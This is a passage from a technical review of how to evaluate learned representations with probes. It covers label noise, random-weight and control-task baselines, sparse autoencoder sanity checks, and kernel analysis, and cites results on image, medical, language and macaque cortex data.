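| Encoder | All features | Best number of components | Accuracy with that number | Gain | Gain from random directions |
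|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 49.0% | about 60 | 85.0% | 36.0 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 64.0% | about 40 | 76.7% | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| VGG-16 | 60.4% | about 60 | 73.2% | 12.8 | 6.7 |

Random directions give between half and three quarters of the gain here, so much of the improvement comes from giving the probe fewer features. The rest depends on which directions remain. Wang and Zhang measured how far apart the classes' average features are along each component. The first 40 components contained at least 98.5 per cent of this separation for every encoder, but the first 60 contained only 59 per cent of the total variance in EfficientNet's features. The later components vary a good deal but hardly separate the class averages, so a probe loses little without them and has fewer ways to fit wrong labels.

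The gains in the table are somewhat overstated, because the number of components was chosen by test accuracy. When Wang and Zhang chose it on the 1,000 validation images instead, EfficientNet-B0 reached 84.1 per cent. Tuning $C$ with all the features did better still, and for every encoder at both noise levels it beat combining selected components with a tuned penalty, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. They therefore recommend using the sweep to diagnose the problem and ordinary tuning to solve it. A penalty on squared weights already reduces the influence of low-variance directions without discarding them.

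The effect is much weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Using all the features was best when 20 per cent of labels were wrong. Removing components gained 1.7 points when 40 per cent were wrong and 4.3 points when 60 per cent were wrong. The study covers only small training sets, artificial label errors spread evenly over the classes, and convolutional encoders trained with labels. Vision transformers trained without labels, which lead most current rankings, may behave differently.

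### Label noise in medical images

Real labelling errors are rarely spread evenly, because people confuse classes that look alike. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, cite disagreement rates of 10 to 40 per cent among experts who label skin images. They simulated such errors by changing labels in the ISIC2019 dataset to a similar diagnosis, for instance from melanoma to an ordinary mole. ISIC2019 has 25,331 skin photographs in eight diagnostic categories. Their probe was a small neural network trained on frozen features.

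They compared ordinary training with methods designed to handle wrong labels. One method, adapted from earlier work, first trains a linear classifier on all the examples. The network then trains only on examples whose given label matches the classifier's prediction, and a second round of filtering follows. Another method, ELR, penalises the probe for departing from the predictions it made early in training, before it had fitted many wrong labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the eight categories, with 40 per cent of labels wrong.

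| Encoder | Features | Ordinary training | Filtering | ELR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 768 | 53.6% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| BiomedCLIP | 512 | 51.8% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 50.7% |

BiomedCLIP leads ResNet50 by 5.8 points with ordinary training but trails it by 1.2 points with filtering. Such scores typically vary by about a point between runs, so the new order is uncertain, but that variation is too small to explain the loss of BiomedCLIP's original lead. Of the three encoders, ResNet50 has the most features and gains the most from filtering. This fits the pattern in CIFAR-10, although three encoders are too few to establish a trend.

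The best way to handle wrong labels also depends on the kind of error. For DINOv2, filtering scored 3.4 points higher than ELR when 40 per cent of labels were changed to similar diagnoses, but 3.7 points lower when the same share were changed at random. A linear probe was only slightly more robust than the small network, losing 21 points rather than 23 when 40 per cent of labels were changed at random, and it was less accurate at every noise level.

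The choice of score matters here as well. A third method, Co-Teaching, trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other to train on. When labels changed to similar diagnoses, it classified 68.1 per cent of the images correctly, but its balanced accuracy was only 35.1 per cent. It no longer recognised any images from three of the rarer categories, including a skin cancer.

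Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) report another reversal in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, this time with encoders that were fine-tuned rather than frozen. They trained on 15,000 chest X-rays and measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model scores a random image with a finding higher than a random image without it. With the original labels, DINOv3 scored 90.3 per cent, DINOv2 scored 89.0, and an encoder trained on ImageNet labels scored 86.4. When 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, DINOv3 fell to last place with 77.9 per cent, behind the ImageNet encoder with 80.7 and DINOv2 with about 80.3.

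This evidence is weaker than it looks. When 20 per cent of labels were wrong, DINOv3's lead over the ImageNet encoder grew to 7.3 points, which puts the ImageNet encoder's score at about 77.3. That score then rose when the noise doubled. Extra wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs. The published error ranges come from resampling the test images and do not include this variation. The result also depends heavily on one finding, partial collapse of the lung, on which DINOv3 lost 33.9 points and the ImageNet encoder lost 1.2. Averaged over the 11 findings, that difference comes to three points, slightly more than DINOv3's final deficit.

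### Where label noise made little difference

Studies of language models have found smaller effects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B with the features that a sparse autoencoder computes from them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They expected the sparse features to help when labels are unreliable, because many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

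One study compared sparse features with full activations on 113 binary classification tasks, with between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels flipped. For each task, it trained logistic regression on the full activations and on the 128 sparse features whose averages differed most between the classes. On average, the sparse features were not ahead with correct labels, and they brought no meaningful improvement at any noise level.

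This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 results, where using fewer features helped a lot. One likely reason is that Kantamneni and colleagues compared their sparse features with a stronger baseline. They normally choose the regularisation of each probe by validation, whereas the large gains on CIFAR-10 were measured against a fixed $C = 1$. Wrong labels also make the feature selection worse, because selecting features by their class averages uses the labels.

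Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, tested how sensitive their evaluation of sparse autoencoders was to the quality of a linear probe. They trained logistic regression to recognise 27 concepts in a language model's activations, using pairs of words that differ in one respect. For each concept, they found the sparse feature that correlated best with the probe's predicted probability. The average correlation fell only slightly when they flipped 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the labels, and it stayed stable when they lowered $C$, the inverse regularisation strength, from 1 to as little as 0.001.

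These results concern milder conditions and a different measure. In the Gaussian model with two classes, 15 per cent wrong labels correspond to losing about half of the training set, whereas 40 per cent correspond to losing 96 per cent. Liu and colleagues measured agreement between a probe and individual features, and this agreement can stay high even if the probe's accuracy changes. Their test shows that moderate label noise does not necessarily disrupt an evaluation, but they did not rank encoders by accuracy.

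### Wrong labels in the validation and test sets

Tuning worked well on CIFAR-10 partly because the 1,000 validation labels were correct. Someone who has only unreliable labels must tune on those. If a share $\eta$ of the validation labels is wrong, with errors spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes, a probe with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\frac{\eta}{K-1}.$$

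For 10 classes and 40 per cent wrong labels, this equals $0.044 + 0.556a$. The measured accuracy still rises with the true accuracy, so the best setting remains the best on average, but differences shrink by almost half. The tuned EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-18 probes, with true accuracies of 85.9 and 78.6 per cent, would have measured accuracies of 52.2 and 48.1 per cent. Estimating EfficientNet's true accuracy as precisely as with correct labels would take nearly seven times as many validation examples. The same formula applies to a test set, where wrong labels can make a small lead hard to detect but do not reverse it on average.

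Label errors between similar classes are more harmful. Suppose that 40 per cent of melanomas are labelled as moles, and that a certain kind of image shows a melanoma 70 per cent of the time and a mole otherwise. These images will be labelled "mole" 58 per cent of the time, since $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$. A probe that predicts "mole" for them will therefore score higher in validation on these labels, even though most of them show melanomas. More validation data with the same labelling errors would not correct the mistake.

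Kantamneni and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing two fixed probing methods in their label-noise experiment. In their other experiments, they used validation scores to choose the best of several methods for each task, but wrong validation labels would have made that choice arbitrary.

They also found signs of wrong labels in CoLA, an established benchmark of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three large language models judged 1,000 of its sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the official label in 25 per cent of cases. An earlier check by human speakers had found 13 per cent disagreement, so the models' own mistakes may explain some of the difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the majority verdicts as the correct answers, logistic regression on the activations, a probe on 128 sparse features and a single sparse feature were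 about equally accurate overall. But on the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature did best and logistic regression did worst. Scoring against the official labels would count the single feature's correct answers on those sentences as errors.

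## Baselines that show what the classifier learned by itself

A probe learns from its own labelled examples, so it can score well with little help from the encoder. In English news text, a lookup table that assigns each word its most frequent part-of-speech tag is correct for 89.9 per cent of words, without an encoder. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, report this figure and find that a probe using a trained encoder's features reaches 96.9 per cent. The encoder's advantage over the table is 7 points, much less than the probe's accuracy alone suggests.

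Evaluators can measure how much of the accuracy comes from the probe by repeating the evaluation without the encoder's training. They train the probe on raw inputs, like the spectrograms in the speech study, or on features from an encoder with random weights. They can also keep the trained encoder and replace the labels with random ones, which shows how much the probe can memorise.

### Raw pixels and random weights

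*On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) compares trained networks with raw pixels and with networks that have random weights. The networks slide small filters over an image, square the responses and add up neighbouring ones. The results below are for grey-scale CIFAR-10 images, and the pixel baseline is a linear SVM.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
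| Raw pixels | 28.2% |
| Best network with random weights | 53.2% |
| Best trained network | 59.5% |

Accuracy is 31.3 points higher with the trained network than with raw pixels, but a network with random weights already accounts for 25 of those points. Unsupervised learning may account for less than the remaining 6.3 points, because Saxe and colleagues also fine-tuned the trained networks with labels.

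They partly explain why random filters work. For any filter, a striped pattern at the filter's strongest frequency produces close to the largest possible response, and shifting the stripes sideways makes little difference. The architecture therefore detects particular frequencies and tolerates small movements before it has learned anything, and both properties help with recognising objects. When they used a different random filter at every position, instead of sliding the same filter across the image, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, so most of the gain over raw pixels must come from something other than the sliding.

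A network with random weights reached 95.2 per cent accuracy on NORB. That is two points below the K-means features of Coates and colleagues, but above three earlier trained networks, which scored between 92.8 and 94.4 per cent. Saxe and colleagues recommend averaging the random-weight score over several draws, because scores vary a lot between draws, and reporting it next to the trained score.

For text, the equivalent of raw pixels is a simple count of words or characters. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses sequences of three to five characters as a baseline for its probes on a language model. Such baselines can reveal shortcuts in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single sparse feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT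 texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A classifier given only the last character could have used the same cue.

### Untrained encoders and the supply of labels

Zhang and Bowman tested untrained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. Their probe was a small network with 1,000 hidden units. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,327 categories that describe how it combines with its neighbours. The table compares the lookup table, the first layer of an untrained LSTM, and the better layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

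| Task | Labels used | Lookup table | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | all | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| | 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | all | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| | 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

Training the encoder adds only three points to part-of-speech accuracy when the classifier is trained on all the labels, but 20 points when it is trained on 1 per cent of them. With 1 per cent of the labels, the untrained encoder also does worse than the lookup table.

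Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each vector in an arbitrary but consistent way, so that a probe trained on enough labels can memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a vector. Probes did better with the untrained LSTMs than with any trained one, so the trained encoders' lead in tagging can't come from better preserving the identity of the surrounding words.

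Whether an encoder beats this baseline can also depend on the number of labels. An autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input sentence, scored 91.8 per cent on parts of speech with all the labels, two points below the untrained LSTM. With 1 per cent of the labels, it scored 80.1 per cent, almost six points above the untrained LSTM.

### Control tasks

Random weights show what an architecture provides without training, but they do not show how much a probe could memorise from the trained features. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by keeping the features and changing the labels. They used ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, and built the control task for part-of-speech tagging as follows.

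1. List the word types in the corpus, which means each distinct word once.
2. For each word type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same probabilities as in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in the training and the test sentences, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same features with these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

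If each word is given an arbitrary tag, "run" might be a preposition everywhere. No rule of grammar predicts this, so the probe has to recognise the word from its features and memorise its tag. It can still do well on the test sentences, because most of their words also occur in training. Pimentel and colleagues give the accuracy of a perfect memoriser as $1 - u(1-m)$, where $u$ is the share of test words that are new and $m$ is the share of those new words that have the most frequent tag. With 3 per cent new words and $m = 0.13$, the accuracy is 97.4 per cent.

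Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer, in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

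The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it can memorise far more random ones, so the extra accuracy may reflect the network's own capacity. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and more than triples selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not help here.

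Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type is arbitrarily assigned to attach always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of $-0.7$. The arbitrary rule was slightly easier for the probe to learn, but this does not mean that the features lack grammatical information. A simpler, bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but an accuracy of only 89.0 per cent. Hewitt and Liang accept that an evaluator might prefer the network here, since the simpler probe seems unable to extract some of the syntax.

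### Which ELMo layer is better

Several earlier studies found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. With a linear probe, however, the second layer has higher selectivity. The untrained network in the table is an LSTM with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Features | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
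| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probe accuracy is hardly better on the second layer than on the untrained network, and with a nonlinear probe it is 0.1 points worse. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on the untrained network and on the first layer get much of their accuracy by recognising words. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so a probe that does well there has to rely on something the encoder learned.

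This explanation is plausible, but these results aren't enough to establish it. The second layer leads by 5.4 points in selectivity because its accuracy is 6.0 points lower on the random tags and only 0.6 points lower on the real ones. An encoder could raise its selectivity in the same way by discarding information about word identity, without representing grammar any better. Measuring accuracy on ambiguous words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, would test the explanation more directly. Selectivity is more useful for detecting that a probe can memorise than for ranking representations.

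### The case for the best probe

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available. They argue that "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" are not competing explanations, because in information-theoretic terms a probe can learn the task only if the features contain the information. They also object to penalising memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language, and to giving each word a single label, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult.

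They prefer to keep the real labels and change the representation. A control function $c$ turns a word's vector $R$ into something that contains less information, such as the identity of the word without its sentence. The gain is the extra information about the label $T$ in the full vector:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R).$$

The true gain cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues estimated it by training 50 networks of different sizes for each representation and using the one with the best validation loss. The table shows the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits, for BERT and for two control functions: fastText's context-free vectors and a one-hot code, which only identifies the word.

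| Task | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| English, dependency label | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Tamil, dependency label | 1.17 | 1.23 | 2.44 |

For English, BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits on parts of speech and 0.55 bits on dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words. The estimated gain on parts of speech was positive in only five of 11 languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, which makes tagging a poor test of an encoder that reads whole sentences. The lookup table's 89.9 per cent accuracy supports this.

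With perfect probes, however, the gain would measure how much a sentence reveals about the label beyond the word itself. As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, this amount is a fact about language and would be the same for any encoder that preserves the sentence. Their Tamil results show how far real probes are from this ideal. FastText and the one-hot code both identify the word, so BERT's gain over each should be the same, but the estimates are 0.06 bits over fastText and 1.27 bits over the one-hot code. The probe had fewer than 6,000 training words, and a one-hot code reveals nothing about a word outside that set. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on how easily a probe can learn from each representation, which is also what Hewitt and Liang wanted to know.

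*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replies that changing the labels is equivalent to changing the representation if the control is random. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes description length as an alternative that does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. It tests a method that learns a prompt for the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random tags. Judged by selectivity, it would be the least trustworthy method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A high control score can come partly from the representation, because random tags depend only on the word and a pretrained model represents words well.

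### Controls for probes on recent language models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probes, but it describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs and omits the rule that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) keeps the rule, but several other recent studies do not.

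The omission matters because a probe cannot learn random labels that never recur. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and trains probes with cross-validation. Knowing the random answers to some questions doesn't help predict the others, so even a very large probe should score about 25 per cent on this control. Selectivity is then accuracy minus chance. The paper reports selectivity of more than 25 points where the model produces its answer and less than 10 at another position. This is evidence that the answer is easier to read where the model produces it, but it does not rule out a probe with too much capacity, although the paper uses it for that purpose.

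*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples, and its control probes score almost exactly at the level expected from position alone. This result is useful as a check for leakage, because a higher control score would have shown that labels were leaking from the training set into the test set.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the original design more carefully. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Earlier states lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes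 scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Controls can also show that a high score is easy to reach. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes on six language models seemed to recover an object's colour, ranking the right answer among their top ten guesses more than 88 per cent of the time. They did equally well on the control task. There were only about eight colours, so ten guesses were almost certain to include the right one.

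*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a version of BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to emotional scenes in a dead fish. The paper recommends comparing every result with one from a randomised copy of the same network. For probes, this comparison removed some apparent discoveries and made others much smaller.

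### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

A sparse autoencoder adds another learned step between the language model and the probe, so evaluators need to know how much each part contributes to the probe's accuracy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a layer of Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of their weights at or near random values. For each concept, they selected the feature whose average differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a probe on it.

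In one setting, the fully trained autoencoder reached an accuracy of 0.70, and another with random encoder weights reached 0.65. In the second autoencoder, training could adjust only the thresholds at which features become active and the decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the features. Guessing would give 0.50, so the second autoencoder had three quarters of the first one's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, because with 73,728 to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

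In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders did much better than a random baseline on the same kind of test, but that baseline used a language model with random weights, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model. These results suggest that the probing scores depend mostly on what the language model learned, and only slightly on what the autoencoder learned. On other measures, even randomizing the language model can make little difference. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated ratings of the features' interpretability were often similar for trained and random models.

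Researchers should also compare a probe on an autoencoder's features with a plain probe on the original activations. Kantamneni and colleagues show how much the result depends on whether both probes get the same input. When both used only the last token of a text, the probe on sparse features did better on 2.2 per cent of datasets. That share rose to 19.6 per cent when it could use every token while the plain probe still used only the last. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the plain probe could also use every token, through an attention mechanism.

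### Random feature selection

A random baseline is just as informative when researchers choose a subset of existing features. In *Worse than Random*, Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues (2027) compared eight methods that select features without labels with picking the same number of features at random. They used 23 datasets and five classifiers, including an SVM, and averaged the random baseline over 100 draws.

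No method was significantly better than random selection with any classifier. Across all datasets and measures, including clustering tests, the methods scored more than two standard deviations below the random average in 34 per cent of cases and more than two above it in 21 per cent. If the eight methods had been compared only with one another, one would still have ranked first.

The likely reason is that in most of these datasets, almost any subset of the features contains enough information for the task. Selecting the features with the highest variance did worse than random selection on all seven image datasets, probably because it picks many redundant neighbouring pixels. Two of the methods clearly beat random selection on madelon, an artificial dataset with a few useful features among many that contain only noise. Most of the standard datasets are therefore a poor test of feature selection,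 and the study doesn't show that it is useless.

### Information present and information used

A probe that beats all these baselines shows that the encoder has made some information available, but not that the model uses it. Suppose two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, both equal the label, and the model's next layer gives $z_2$ a weight of zero. A probe on $z_2$ would be perfectly accurate, but changing $z_2$ would never affect the model's output. This distinction is important for explaining how the model reaches its answers, but not for finding features for a new classifier.

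Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues that finds the directions a linear probe relies on, removes them from the features, and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

The result can mislead either way. If behaviour changes little, the model may have switched to another source of the same information. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information, because other directions may still contain it. In the earlier SVM example with a large $C$, the probe puts all its weight on feature 1. If that feature were removed, a new probe would still get 80 per cent of the labels right using feature 2.

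Wang and colleagues measure how strongly a model's training loss responds to small changes along a probe's directions, relative to random directions, and subtract the same quantity for a control probe. In the language model Pythia-1B, this sensitivity for parts of speech peaked within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined, while probe performance usually kept rising. Probe performance is therefore a poor guide to how much the loss depends on a property at a given point in training. But sensitivity to small changes does not show what would happen if the information were missing.

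Steering can also succeed where probes fail. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, adding a suitable vector to a model's activations made most of the models perform the object-colour task, with success rates between 48 and 90 per cent, but no probe tested recovered the colour from those activations better than its control.

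## Measuring accuracy at every level of classifier complexity

When 40 per cent of the training labels were wrong, EfficientNet-B0 ranked last of three image encoders at the default regularisation strength but first once the strength was tuned. A ranking measured at one setting may not hold for a simpler or more flexible classifier. Kernel analysis therefore measures accuracy over the whole range of complexity, from a classifier that can separate only a few large groups of examples to one that can fit any labels.

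### How kernel analysis works

The method builds on a result in *On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces* (Braun, Buhmann and Müller, 2008) about where a kernel stores information about the labels. The method has six steps.

1. Encode $n$ labelled examples and compute the similarity of every pair with a Gaussian kernel, $K_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. The similarity is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$.
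2. Find the eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of this matrix and order them by eigenvalue, largest first. Each eigenvector, or kernel principal component, assigns one number to every example.
3. Fit the labels $Y$ by least squares on the first $k$ components. Because the components are perpendicular and have length 1, the fit is $\hat Y_k = \sum_{i\le k}(u_i\cdot Y)\,u_i$.
4. Plot the accuracy, $1 - \lVert Y - \hat Y_k\rVert^2/\lVert Y\rVert^2$, against $k$.
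5. Repeat with several widths and keep the best accuracy at each $k$.
6. Take the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy over all values of $k$.

"Accuracy" here means the share of the labels' variation that the fit reproduces. Some versions use the share of examples classified correctly instead.

The leading components change slowly across the feature space, so a classifier fitted on a few of them can have only a smooth, simple boundary. Later components add finer local detail. In a toy problem with 12 points, the error is 50 per cent with one component, 25 per cent with two or three, and zero with four.

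Complexity can also be measured by the number of support vectors, the training examples that determine an SVM's boundary. In *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (2010), Montavon, Braun and Müller preferred to count components for two reasons. A larger model keeps all the components of a smaller one, whereas an SVM may drop earlier support vectors as it grows. The leading components also change little as the number of examples increases.

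The order of the components matters because signal and noise are distributed differently among them. Braun and colleagues split the labels into noise and a part that the inputs predict. They proved that if the kernel suits the problem, the predictable part lies almost entirely in a limited number of leading components, even in small samples. The noise spreads roughly evenly over all the components.

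Braun and colleagues used this to distinguish two problems, each with 100 training points, on which kernel regression did about equally badly. One target was a rapidly oscillating sine wave with little noise, and the other was a smooth curve with much more. The normalised test errors were 43.7 and 44.4 per cent. Their two estimates of the number of relevant components were 50 and 25 for the sine wave, while both were 9 for the smooth curve. The sine wave needed more data, and its error fell to 2.4 per cent with 1,000 points, but more data could not have removed the noise from the other problem.

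### A four-component example

The alignment of component $i$ with the labels is $a_i = (u_i\cdot Y)^2/\lVert Y\rVert^2$. The alignments add up to 1, and the accuracy with $k$ components is the sum of the first $k$ alignments. Two representations of the same four examples, A and B, might have alignments of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 for A, and 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 for B.

| Components $k$ | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
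|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Area (average) | 0.89 | 0.40 |

A simple classifier does well on A because the first component holds most of the label information. On B, the classifier needs the last component, which usually captures the finest and least reliable detail. The area gives the four components weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so it is larger when the label information lies in earlier components.

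Both representations reach 1 at full complexity because four perpendicular components can reproduce any four labels, including random ones. Random labels align equally with each component on average, which gives an area of 0.625 for four examples and nearly 0.5 for several hundred. A score of 0.5 on a large dataset therefore means the representation is useless for the task.

### Better representations layer by layer

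In their 2010 paper, Montavon and colleagues analysed three networks trained on 45,000 handwritten digits. One was fully connected, the second had the same design but started from weights learned without labels, and the third was convolutional. The researchers computed the kernel components from 2,500 images that the networks had not trained on, and measured the error on another 7,500. In all three networks, later layers needed fewer components to reach a given accuracy.

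The networks differed more when they had not trained on digit labels. With random weights, the first layers of the convolutional network still improved slightly on raw pixels, while every layer of the plain network made digits harder to recognise. The team also trained the networks to tell upright digits from rotated or flipped ones. The early layers of the convolutional and pretrained networks then helped to recognise digits, but the plain network's layers were worse than random ones.

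Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, extended the analysis to grey-scale CIFAR-10 images. They plotted two errors for each curve, one from fitting and scoring on the same examples and one from two-fold cross-validation, to bracket the value expected with unlimited data. On digits, the plain network separated the classes mainly in its first layers, and the other two did so later. On CIFAR-10, the plain network separated the classes in its last layer, while the other two did so gradually over several layers.

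The 2011 results are weaker evidence about new images because the analysis used the same 10,000 examples the networks were trained on. Every label had therefore already influenced the features, and cross-validating the final fit cannot correct for that. The 2010 experiment avoided the problem by using separate images.

### A benchmark for cortex and networks

*The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2013) used kernel analysis to compare artificial encoders with macaque visual cortex. The images were of the same kind as in the 2014 study, but came in sets with low, medium and high variation. The low-variation set had 490 images and kept each object's position, size and angle fixed. The medium and high sets had 1,960 images each and varied all three, more widely in the high set.

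Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT cortex and 128 in V4, an earlier stage of the same pathway. The team ran the analysis with three kernel widths on ten subsets, each containing 80 per cent of the images. The table gives the average areas.

| Representation | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT cortex | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 cortex | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
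| Simple model of primary visual cortex | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Three-layer network, best of about 500 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Coates, Karpathy and Ng's network (2012) | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Le and colleagues' network (2012) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues' network (2012) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The three-layer network ranks first at low variation but near the bottom at high variation, where scores of 0.52 and 0.53 are barely above the 0.5 expected from random labels. IT cortex and the Krizhevsky network keep most of their label information in the leading components even when objects move, turn and change size.

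Cadieu and colleagues called the Krizhevsky network's lead over IT at high variation a major milestone, but they compared 4,096 noise-free features with 168 noisy recording sites. When they extrapolated to an unlimited number of sites, IT reached 0.75 at high variation, level with the network, and 0.91 at medium variation, well ahead of it. When they matched noise and feature counts in 2014, the same network scored below the IT sites.

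They chose kernel analysis over cross-validated accuracy because the complexity of a trained classifier's boundary depends on the size and choice of its training set. Both can strongly affect accuracy, but a single score does not show by how much. The compact and large representations discussed earlier support this argument, since their ranking reversed at about 310 labels.

But the area under the curve also depends on the number of examples, because the horizontal axis shows $k$ as a fraction of that number. Suppose one representation has 60 per cent of its label alignment in the first component and the rest spread evenly over the others, as noise would be. Its area is 0.80 with any number of images. Another has all its alignment spread evenly over the first 50 components. Its area is 0.76 with 100 images and 0.98 with 1,000, so the ranking reverses. Plotting accuracy against $k$ itself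 would avoid this rescaling. The benchmark holds the images fixed within each set, so comparisons down a column are fair, but the low-variation set has only a quarter as many images as the others.

### Scoring examples left out of the fit

The 2013 benchmark fitted and scored the same images, which is why every curve ended at full accuracy. In the 2014 study, Cadieu and colleagues replaced the least-squares fit with kernel ridge regression, which uses all the components but shrinks the less important ones. For a penalty $\lambda$, the coefficients are

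$$\Theta = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}Y,$$

and the error on example $i$, when the model is trained on all the others, is

$$e_i = \frac{\Theta_i}{\bigl[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr]_{ii}}.$$

They plotted 1 minus the mean of $e_i^2$ against $1/\lambda$, so complexity increases as the penalty weakens. They scaled the labels so that a classifier scores 0 if it always predicts zero and 1 if it predicts perfectly.

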